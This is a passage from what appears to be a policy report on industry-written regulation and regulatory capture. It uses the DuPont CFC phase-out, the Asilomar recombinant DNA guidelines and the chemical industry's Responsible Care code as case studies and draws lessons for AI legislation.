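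Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is sincere, though actions against its own commercial interests, such as withholding a profitable model, are better evidence than statements. Sincerity is also a limited guide to the quality of a proposal. A company that fears its own technology will probably still think its own testing methods are the right ones and write them into its draft. A company that cares only about profit may want strong rules for everyone if an accident at one developer would ruin the market for all of them.

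### What a finished draft buys

Whatever its motive, a company could simply tell a legislator what it wants. Writing the bill for her has two further advantages.

A company can shape its own regulation by supplying labour to legislators. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) models lobbying as a gift of information, political intelligence and legislative work to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist, rather than as a way to buy votes or mainly to change minds. A member of Congress might care about five subjects but have only enough staff to write bills on two. A company that gives her a competent draft on one of the other three changes what she does that year without changing her opinions. If the company offers drafts only to members who favour light rules, Congress will see more bills with light rules, even though every sponsor believes in her bill.

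Companies can supply government staff as well as regulatory text. One interviewee, a former staffer, told Wei and colleagues that some government roles depend on outside funding, which companies can provide, and that technical experts in congressional offices sometimes make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. That may be because the experts can see what wouldn't work, or because they sympathize with the industry.

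The second advantage is control over which proposal gets voted on. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 that whoever decides this has considerable power if voters can only accept the proposal or keep the status quo. Suppose that on the previous section's scale, where 0 is no rule and 1 is the strictest conceivable, present law is at 0.2, the legislator wants 0.8, and the company wants 0.3, perhaps because it already does that much and wants its rivals to do the same.

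If the company proposes a bill at 0.3 and no one can amend it, the legislator votes for it, because 0.3 is closer to her preferred 0.8 than the current 0.2 is. The company gets exactly what it wants, and she gets a sixth of the change she wanted. If she can amend the bill, she moves it to 0.8. A company that foresaw this would not offer a bill, because it prefers 0.2 to 0.8.

In the previous section, a legislator benefited from binding herself to the text of a better-informed company with a small bias. Here she knows what she wants, and the gap between her and the company is 0.5, so she gains nothing by giving up the power to amend.

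Congress can almost always amend a bill, but a company's draft can come close to take-it-or-leave-it if it arrives late in a session, if it is part of a larger package, if the company says it will oppose any changed version, or if the committee's staff have no time to write an alternative. A state attorney general or a safety group can fix the last problem without much expense by offering a rival draft, which gives legislators something else to vote for.

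If a federal bill would preempt state laws, she should compare it with the laws the states would otherwise pass. Suppose the states would reach 0.5 if Congress did nothing. A preemptive federal law at 0.3 would then leave her worse off than no federal law, even though it looks like an improvement on today's 0.2. The company now has a much stronger reason to want the bill, because without it the law would end up 0.2 away from the company's ideal, twice as far as it is today. So the prospect of state laws can lead a company to ask for federal regulation even if it was fairly content with the existing law.

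She can't be certain what the states will do. If the harm from a wrong rule is again the square of its distance from the right one, the harm is 0.25 with the company's bill. Without the bill, it is 0.36 if the states stay at 0.2 and 0.09 if they reach 0.5. The bill is therefore worth having only if she thinks the chance of the states reaching 0.5 is below about 41%. If the bill instead sets 0.3 as a minimum and lets states go further, she doesn't need to estimate that chance, because the bill helps if the states do nothing and does no harm if they act, unless they take the federal law to mean that the problem is solved.

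### DuPont and the ozone layer

The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is an often cited example of a company profiting from a rule that also did a great deal of good. CFCs were used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. In the mid-1970s the American chemical company DuPont had more than half of US capacity for making them and nearly a quarter of the world's.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. It also asked for a delay of two or three years and warned that the industries involved employed more than 200,000 Americans. Oregon banned CFCs in aerosols, consumer brands abandoned them, and federal agencies followed. This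 left American manufacturers with too much capacity, and the real price of CFCs did not rise for more than a decade.

DuPont had identified several substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s. They were either too toxic or too expensive, and no customer would pay more while ordinary CFCs were on sale, so DuPont stopped funding the research in the early 1980s. It also helped organise a trade association to resist further regulation.

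In 1985, British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole. The next year two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried, and in September 1986 DuPont came out in support of international limits. Its business interest had also changed. The company expected substitutes for CFCs to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the main CFCs, in specialised markets with few competitors. Only governments could create those markets, by restricting the cheaper CFCs. Buyers would not resist much, since the coolant made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

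DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition away from CFCs, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed 10. The company eventually backed the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which required only a 50 percent cut by the end of the century. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont officials preferred this watered-down treaty to stricter American rules. In March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty countries agreed to a full phase-out in 1990. INSEAD's business-school case study *DuPont's Choice* (2026) notes that the ozone layer did begin to heal.

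People still disagree about why DuPont changed sides. DuPont told a House committee that its 1988 decision was voluntary, unilateral and based on the scientific consensus, and stressed that it came two years before governments agreed to do the same. A company official told Congress that nobody had mentioned the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed DuPont staff, think that the company made the important decision in 1986 because it believed it would have a competitive advantage in substitutes. They also report that DuPont's vice-president for external affairs wanted the company to announce first to get most of the credit. Some observers have suggested that expiring patents played a part, which DuPont officials denied. Greenpeace, in *Du Pont*, a hostile case study, argued that the industry had used the treaty to protect its profits, since the treaty let developing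 countries go on using CFCs until 2010 and some substitutes until 2040.

The timing can't settle the dispute, because the science and the company's interests shifted in the same years. But the theory that DuPont wanted regulation to raise its rivals' costs has a weak point. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reports that when DuPont announced the phase-out, it led in developing substitutes but faced intense competition from foreign chemical companies that were also developing them.

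DuPont did not control what happened after the 1987 agreement. Congress taxed the windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and set an eventual ban on HCFC-22, then the most widely used substitute. Much of the electronics industry switched to cleaning with water, or stopped cleaning altogether, instead of waiting for DuPont's product. Falkner (2005) calls the 1987 agreement a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, and credits later developments with transforming it. By 1991 DuPont had invested in substitutes and was urging the EPA to move faster. If the 1987 text had been final, DuPont's support would have helped lock in a rule that new scientific findings made outdated within six months.

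### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2013), who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. Under their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, regulation is captured when it consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Someone alleging capture must therefore say what rule would have served the public and why, show that the actual rule departs from it in the industry's favour, and show that the industry intended and caused this. A meeting between a company and a regulator proves none of these, and neither does a rule that a company likes, as DuPont's case illustrates.

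Moss and Carpenter also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation does more good than harm but less good than it could. They suspect that strong capture is much rarer and that nearly every regulatory system is weakly captured. This report's two conditions for judging a rule follow a similar division but do not depend on who was to blame. Weak capture is a reason to repair a law, while strong capture may be a reason to repeal it. A second essay in ProMarket says that capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a whole regime and that capture is difficult to measure.

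### Two studies of AI companies' influence

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, including four in Europe, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a table of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI at the time.

| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it as important (of 17) |
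|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials see | 9 |
| Status as technical experts or celebrities | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none, the opposite of the over-regulation in Stigler's theory. Most also thought that American AI policy did not yet amount to capture. They would have struggled to show capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because they named 14 different goals for AI regulation between them, and only preventing harm came up in more than half of the interviews.

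Interviews can uncover things that leave no public record, such as dinners or a company's private resistance to regulation it publicly supports. But the numbers in the table only show what a small, non-random group of experts had in mind after reading a list, and a channel that 15 people named may have less effect than one that 7 named. The study also excluded, by design, any influence that benefited the public, so it can't help a legislator decide whether the influence she is dealing with does.

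In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping technology and "playing victim", and looked for them in 100 news articles. The researchers had collected 25 of the articles themselves. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people read each article. The team found 249 instances, most commonly attempts to shape public debate and ways of evading existing law. The most frequent arguments were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15). Complaints about inconsistent rules, the usual argument for preemption, appeared in 7. The team concluded that policymakers should treat the capture of AI regulation as an emergency.

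The two readers of each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They discussed their differences and dropped any label they couldn't agree on, but such low initial agreement suggests another team would have counted differently. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles, as lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles the researchers had collected and 3% of the Reuters stories.

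Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent of capture or the effect of the mechanisms, yet they conclude that their findings show the "breadth and depth of regulatory capture". By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the findings show attempts at influence, and some of the instances aren't even that. A company that ignores copyright law, for example, is breaking a rule, not getting it changed in its favour. The list is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as evidence of capture.

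Both studies rank framing the debate at or near the top. One relied on experts' answers and the other on news stories, so their agreement is some evidence that the ranking is right. But reporters mostly see what companies say in public, so a search of news stories is likely to miss influence such as giving a draft bill to a congressional office.

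## Asilomar and the recombinant DNA guidelines

The most famous case of experts drafting the rules for their own work concerns recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to splice a gene from one species into bacteria, which then copied it. The people who drafted the safety rules were mainly university scientists, and few worked for companies, but they still had a stake in the outcome because their careers depended on doing the experiments.

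### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing an experiment that would have put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that another scientist telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981 and issued the recombinant DNA guidelines, so his history is a participant's account.

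By 1973 a newly discovered enzyme had made splicing much easier. Researchers at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy put Berg in charge. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. The signatories asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The pause was voluntary, but scientists universally observed it, according to the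 National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

The scientists were racing each other to make discoveries, so going months without these experiments was a real sacrifice and a credible sign that they took the danger seriously. The sacrifice did not fall equally on everyone, though. Stanley Cohen, a Stanford plasmid researcher, learned that Berg's planning group had included no plasmid experts. He feared that the group would single out his field and threatened to write his own letter. Berg then asked him to sign the group's letter.

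### Who met at Asilomar and what they agreed

About 150 scientists met from 24 to 27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Berg made the final decision on whom to invite. About 90 of the scientists were American and the rest came from 12 other countries. About half a dozen of the scientists came from laboratories that companies ran or funded, including Merck, General Electric, Roche and Searle. Four lawyers spoke, and 16 journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. Few of the scientists had worked with dangerous germs. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had, asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted to having very little.

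David Baltimore of MIT opened the meeting by telling the participants that if they could not agree, there was no one else to turn to. On the third evening, lawyers described how courts might hold laboratories liable for accidents, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over the research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. They were acting partly to avoid outside control, much as economists say some companies volunteer for restrictions to head off a law. On the last morning, Berg called for a show of hands on a provisional statement his committee had written overnight. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure.

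The central idea of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* was that containment should match the estimated risk. Containment could be physical, using barriers such as filters and air locks, or biological, using bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory.

| Estimated risk | Physical containment | Biological containment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
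| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | None specified | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays | Existing strains until safer ones were available | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure kept below that outside | Strains clearly impaired outside the laboratory | Inserting random pieces of mammal DNA into bacteria |
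| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all air and waste | Rigorously tested strains confined to the laboratory | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics |
| Too dangerous for now | No existing facility adequate | No existing strain adequate | Copying genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens |

Researchers had a reason to develop weak strains because they could expect less demanding physical containment requirements once a strain was proven weak. Some participants worked overnight during the meeting to design a safer virus for carrying genes. The participants also agreed that standards should be higher at first and change as knowledge improved.

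The 1975 Asilomar meeting dealt only with laboratory safety. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by GMWatch (2025), a group critical of genetic engineering, wrote that it excluded ethical issues such as the alteration of human genes, and possible abuses of the research. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who attended, made a similar complaint that year, according to Inf'OGM (2025).

Weapons were the most obvious abuse of recombinant DNA. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). In 1982 the NIH's advisory committee considered banning the use of recombinant DNA for weapons but decided that the treaty already covered it. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty and sent five scientists to Asilomar, but it was secretly engineering pathogens for use as weapons.

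The participants also paid little attention to commerce. They warned that large-scale use in industry might cause serious problems later, and they deferred growing large cultures of bacteria that could make harmful products. But Stanford and the University of California were already seeking a patent on the splicing method that Cohen had developed with Herbert Boyer. The 1980 Supreme Court case that allowed patents on engineered organisms is named after Ananda Chakrabarty, who attended the conference for General Electric.

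### Rules for those who took federal money

The day after the conference, the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules. Sixteen months later, on 23 June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (1976) released full guidelines, after the committee had debated three versions and a second panel had reviewed them with advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. The guidelines were stricter than the scientists at Asilomar had proposed. They ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4 and banned some experiments.

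The NIH could enforce the guidelines against anyone who took its money. Other federal agencies then imposed the same rules on the researchers they funded, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a brief for Congress (Johnson, 1982). Companies spending their own money did not have to comply, though most chose to. *Chemical & Engineering News* found the same among the drug firms it contacted, in an article filed with a letter by the patent administrator Fornell (1977). It also reported that the firms thought they could meet federal laws better than other laboratories could.

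By 1978 the NIH had concluded that the original guidelines were unnecessarily restrictive, and a revised version took effect that December. Anyone could now propose a change, and the committee had to discuss it in public after at least 30 days' notice. The NIH also added 14 members to the committee, six of them non-biologists. It lowered the containment requirements twice in 1980, and in July 1981 it exempted most experiments with K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies. Baltimore and Allan Campbell, who had also attended Asilomar, proposed turning the remaining guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. In February 1982 the committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

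### Cambridge holds its own hearings

Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory when the NIH issued its guidelines. Some of its own biologists thought the laboratory unsafe, and a local newspaper took up the story. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, who enjoyed fighting with Harvard, called public hearings. Vellucci asked why scientists should do this work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country and where their waste would go. Scientists at Asilomar had treated the hazard as something for laboratories to manage, but Vellucci made it a question of public health, over which the city had wide legal powers.

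In the summer of 1976 the city council imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by four months. It appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky. The board accepted the research in January 1977 but asked for more safeguards than the NIH did, including health monitoring for laboratory staff. The council then banned P4 work, made the NIH guidelines binding throughout the city and set up a committee to supervise the universities. Baltimore complained to MIT's provost that the city now forbade research that the NIH allowed.

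The residents took about five months to understand the subject well enough to write a workable rule. Starting from the NIH guidelines made the job much easier.

### The campaign against federal legislation

The guidelines did not cover private industry, and in 1977 Congress began to consider bills that would regulate it. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill, S. 1217, would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to *Reason*'s "The Scientists' Faustian Bargain," an article hostile to the bill. A House bill, H.R. 11192, followed in February 1978. Full committees in both chambers approved their bills, but neither reached the floor. A 1980 bill that would have required companies and other privately funded laboratories only to notify the government of their work got no further.

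Some of the lobbying was about preemption. Harvard, which had just fought with Cambridge, wanted federal standards to override local ones. According to Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, a 1978 report in the Harvard student newspaper, Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, hired a representative in Washington and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. When an amendment softened the override in the House bill, Harvard withdrew its support. The chairman of the House committee asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a new bill, but congressional staff said the result contained procedural errors. The committee adopted a colleague's version, which restored the strong override. Kennedy wanted cities to be free to set stricter rules, and the disagreement helped to stall the legislation.

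Other scientists opposed regulation outright. The geneticist Lederberg (1977) warned senators of a danger to scientific freedom, and 137 participants in that year's Gordon Conference, the annual meeting whose members had first raised the alarm, signed an open letter against the bills. The most persuasive convert was Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, who in 1974 had circulated a 16-page memorandum asking for tighter restrictions than Berg's group proposed. He then developed a weakened form of K-12 and concluded that experiments with it were harmless. By June 1977 Curtiss (1977) was criticising how the bills defined recombinant DNA. Legislators had more reason to listen to him than to someone who had opposed restrictions from the start.

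The scientists also had evidence. In June 1977 about 50 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, under NIH sponsorship. Their chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, told Fredrickson that they had agreed unanimously that inserting DNA could not turn K-12 into "an epidemic pathogen". Walter Sullivan (1977) reported that researchers there described supporting tests on human volunteers. In another experiment, scientists mixed viruses carrying yeast DNA with a very small amount of the ordinary virus, and the ordinary virus always took over, which suggested that ordinary organisms would outcompete recombinant ones in nature.

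The evidence was relevant and, as far as anyone has shown, accurate, but it addressed only whether K-12 could cause an epidemic. A strain that cannot cause an epidemic might still pass its new genes to hardier bacteria in the gut, or make a substance that harms the person who swallows it. The evidence also applies less to organisms other than K-12. The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics*, argues that great uncertainty remained throughout these years, so the science alone cannot explain why policy changed. In her account, experts at a few meetings narrowed a wide range of possible hazards to the question of epidemics, and scientists and the new biotechnology industry then used the answer to end the controversy.

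Krimsky, as Fredrickson summarises him, criticised how the organisers of Asilomar chose the participants and limited the discussion. He would have invited specialists in infectious disease, and groups concerned with the environment and workers' health. Anderson, who thought the scientists had exaggerated the hazards, also complained that too few people there understood infection. If more specialists in infectious disease had attended, the meeting might have produced looser rules for K-12 and taken other risks more seriously.

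Some critics accused the NIH of relaxing its guidelines to pre-empt Congress. An NIH spokesman told Chira that the proposed changes predated the legislation. Johnson's chronology supports him on the House bill, but a Senate committee had held a hearing on S. 1217 in April 1977, a month before the advisory committee met to consider revisions. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist, objected that the NIH had no programme for measuring the risks. Berg's 1974 letter had included a request for one, and the NIH published a plan for one in April 1979, more than three months after the relaxed guidelines took effect.

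### Cities fill the gap

Since Congress had not acted, companies had to deal with local governments. Scheffler finds that biotechnology firms around San Francisco looked for towns with lenient rules, while firms around Boston often preferred strict rules they could rely on. Biogen wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and in 1980 it chose Cambridge over neighbouring towns. An executive wrote that the battle had already been fought in Cambridge, whereas the other towns might still start one. The city's ordinance had lapsed by accident, and Biogen helped revive and revise it. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted a full annual review of its permit because it was about to spend millions on the site. The council passed the new ordinance eight to one in April 1981.

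Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried to set up in Somerville, which had no rules. The company's founder offered to swallow anything the laboratory made. Residents were unconvinced, partly because scientists themselves had been frightened a few years before, and the company left, ending up in Cambridge too. By 2024, 90 communities in the Boston area had their own rules, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology research.

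### Did the rules do any good?

No one has traced an outbreak or other public harm to this research, and it has transformed medicine. Fredrickson thinks neither fact should count in judging Asilomar, because nobody could have known either in 1975. That is fair to the participants, but a legislator who wants to know whether the rules worked needs to know what would have happened without them. The 1981 exemption is a rough test, because it ended the containment requirement for most work with K-12. If containment had been preventing disasters with K-12, some should have appeared after that. None did, so the rules probably prevented very little harm in that part of the field. They may have done more for experiments with dangerous pathogens, which remained restricted.

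The restrictions hindered research modestly. Harvard researchers said that the Cambridge moratorium had let a California team make a discovery that they themselves could have pursued, and Walter Gilbert, a founder of Biogen, went to a British biological warfare laboratory to clone genes.

Berg was unsure for a while whether he had been right to raise the alarm. Asked about it on television in March 1977, he said that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do" but that he did not know what he would answer if he had to do it again, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025). Seven months later he wrote that experience and further analysis had lowered his estimate of the risk. He later became a firm defender of the conference, arguing in *Nature* in 2008 that the scientists had won the public's trust by acting openly and early, and that this had let the research go ahead.

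The experience of Cambridge, Somerville and Mission Hill, the Boston neighbourhood where the Genetics Institute opened its laboratory, makes it hard to accept all of Berg's argument. People there distrusted the scientists partly because of Asilomar, and came to accept the work after their own officials had examined it. Berg's case for caution is stronger. The scientists didn't know how large the danger was, so they accepted a short pause and strict rules that they could loosen later. It would have been much harder to tighten lax rules after an accident.

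I think the guidelines served the public, mainly because they imposed little burden and were easy to correct. Stronger rules may have been achievable, though. Bills covering industry got through full committees in both chambers, and the universities' demand for preemption helped hold them up. Leaving industry out did little harm because the hazard turned out to be small. Had it been large, the federal rules would have missed most of it, since commercial work soon accounted for 95% or more of the technique's use.

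In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Any proposal that at least 30 participants signed could go forward as an "entreaty", and the participants as a whole did not try to agree on one set of rules. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* counts 27 entreaties, with subjects including mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things) and the combination of AI with biotechnology. Civil society groups issued a statement challenging the meeting's legitimacy and demanding that scientists not regulate themselves, according to the headline and text of GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025).

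### What carries over to AI companies

Frontier developers have already borrowed the idea of matching safeguards to risk. Anthropic modelled the "AI Safety Levels" in its voluntary policy on the levels biological laboratories use. A law on AI would also benefit from a provision for revision like the one in the guidelines, because it will contain mistakes. A legislator who copies that provision should also copy the public notice and the outside members, because the people who comment most on a safety rule are usually those it inconveniences.

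The NIH could enforce its guidelines by cutting off a laboratory's funding, which most of the early researchers depended on. That method would not work on frontier AI developers, because they are funded by investment and sales. A binding rule for them needs a statute, or a government contract large enough that they would not want to lose it.

The people proposing the rules also have different interests. In 1975 most of the scientists had reputations at stake, and a few had patents. In a 2008 article, Berg concluded that scientists at publicly funded institutions should settle the rules with the public early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research. Company scientists already dominate frontier AI research.

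The evidence about recombinant DNA was also easier to check than evidence about frontier AI. Most laboratories used one strain, K-12, which infectious disease specialists could test for themselves, and a finding about it in 1977 was still true in 1981. Frontier developers replace their models within months, and outsiders can test a model before release only if its developer gives them access. When a developer offers reassuring results, a legislator can still ask which of the possible dangers the tests covered, as someone should have asked about Falmouth.

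Boston's experience with biotechnology is limited evidence on whether federal law should preempt state AI laws. Strict local rules did not drive the industry away from Cambridge, and Biogen valued knowing what the rules were. But Biogen also wanted to be near two great universities, and the industry flourished around San Francisco too, where some firms avoided such rules. Companies that warn of a patchwork of state laws may be right about the expense, since an AI developer that sells its models nationwide may have to satisfy every state, whereas a biotechnology company had to satisfy only the town where it built its laboratory.

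## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The NIH could enforce the recombinant DNA guidelines because it paid for the research. In the 1980s chemical companies wrote their own code of conduct, Responsible Care, which had only a trade association to enforce it. Its results are easier to judge than those of most voluntary codes, because since 1987 American factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic releases every year, whether or not they belong to the association.

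### After Bhopal

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked poisonous gas that killed thousands of people. An Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide ran the plant, and another Union Carbide pesticide plant, in Institute, West Virginia, had a leak the following year. Canada's chemical producers launched Responsible Care in 1985. *Voluntary Codes*, a Canadian book on private governance, describes the programme as partly an elaborate management system and partly a statement of moral obligations. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), adopted it in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989.

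No member of the association could repair the industry's reputation alone. According to King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Except for people living within a few miles of a plant, the public did not distinguish between companies, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones. Jennifer Nash, writing for the National Academies, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people see as untrustworthy, lacking self-control or inherently unsafe.

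Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, treat this shared reputation as common land that any company can damage. They found that one chemical company's accident did more harm to other companies after the industry's crisis, and that this harm shrank after the programme began. This is evidence that the programme benefited its members, but not that their plants became safer, because an industry can also protect its reputation by persuading people that it has reformed.

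### What members promised

Companies had to adopt Responsible Care to belong to the association. It had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered relations with neighbours and emergency planning, pollution prevention, process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks), employee health, distribution, and the care of products after sale.

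The codes required companies to follow certain practices but did not set targets for results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company checked these reports. The association's policy was to expel any member that persistently ignored the programme, but it never expelled one. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

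The case for a programme like this relies on gentler pressures. Chief executives with poor records might be embarrassed in front of their peers, managers might come to see safety as part of their job, and companies might learn better methods from one another. The association held thousands of meetings a year for these purposes. But the US Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2017) reports that the association's incident database, set up in 1996, covered 1,500 facilities but held nothing about the causes of accidents or the lessons from them.

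Responsible Care required members to make their safety and environmental policies public. To test this, campaigners at the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member plants in 1992 and asked nine questions about those policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% of the plants responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced voluntary reviews by people from other companies, but the reviewers did not look for breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

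### Why a weak code can attract poor performers

*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) uses Responsible Care to explain the difficulties that such codes face, including free riding. Suppose a clean-up would cost a company $5 million and improve the reputation of the whole industry by $40 million. A company with 2% of the industry would get back $0.8 million, so it has no reason to do it. A company with 20% would get back $8 million and do it even if nobody else did. A code without penalties therefore depends heavily on the largest companies.

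Another difficulty is adverse selection, in which an offer appeals most to those one least wants to accept it. Suppose outsiders can roughly tell how dirty each company is, on a scale from 0 (clean) to 100, until a code gives every member the same badge. If one member is at 20 and another at 80, outsiders who rely on the badge will judge both to be at 50. This improves the dirty company's reputation at the expense of the clean one's, so the clean company may leave, which makes the badge less valuable to the remaining members.

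According to Milgrom's argument about disclosure, covered earlier, companies with good results will publish them, which makes silence suspicious. A badge that any company can get weakens the pressure to publish, because a company with bad results can use the badge to reassure people instead.

King and Lenox found part of this pattern. They counted 130 members among about 1,500 chemical firms in 1990, and 160 by 1996. Members owned about a third of all plants. Large companies, well-known ones and those that made mostly chemicals were more likely to belong, as the theory of free riding predicts. So were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. But King and Lenox did not find that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left.

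Membership may have been stable because it also brought lobbying and other services, which gave clean companies reasons to stay. Many companies had joined for those services before the code existed, so they can hardly have joined to hide behind it. Dirty companies' interest may also have a more innocent explanation, since they had the most to learn.

### Toxic pollution

King and Lenox used the government's Toxic Release Inventory to follow 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

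From 1990 to 1996, members improved on this measure more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year, or about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. But that stricter test relies only on the few companies that joined or left during those years, so it was unlikely to detect a difference.

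King and Lenox's comparison with the years before the programme is more informative. After 1989, non-members' yearly rate of reducing emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. This gap remained significant after they allowed for fixed differences between companies. They suggest that the programme may have had more effect on non-members, perhaps by directing outside pressure towards them.

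The study has several weaknesses. The inventory did not record how much each plant produced, so the researchers estimated plant size from the number of employees. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members, which would have made them look dirtier. The data cover only three years before the programme began, when the reporting system was new.

The more basic problem is that companies chose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems joined, their slow progress would not be the programme's fault. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the effect of joining from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They used facts about a company's other plants that might affect its decision to join but shouldn't affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For example,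 local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join. Its Louisiana plant would then be in the programme too, but the pressure in New Jersey wouldn't directly make that plant cleaner.

An early version of the study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In a simple comparison, members' pollution per employee was about 20% higher than that of similar non-members. After the study corrected for which companies joined, the gap was 3% to 5% and not statistically significant, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Most of the original gap therefore reflected the kind of company that joined, which supports the adverse selection explanation.

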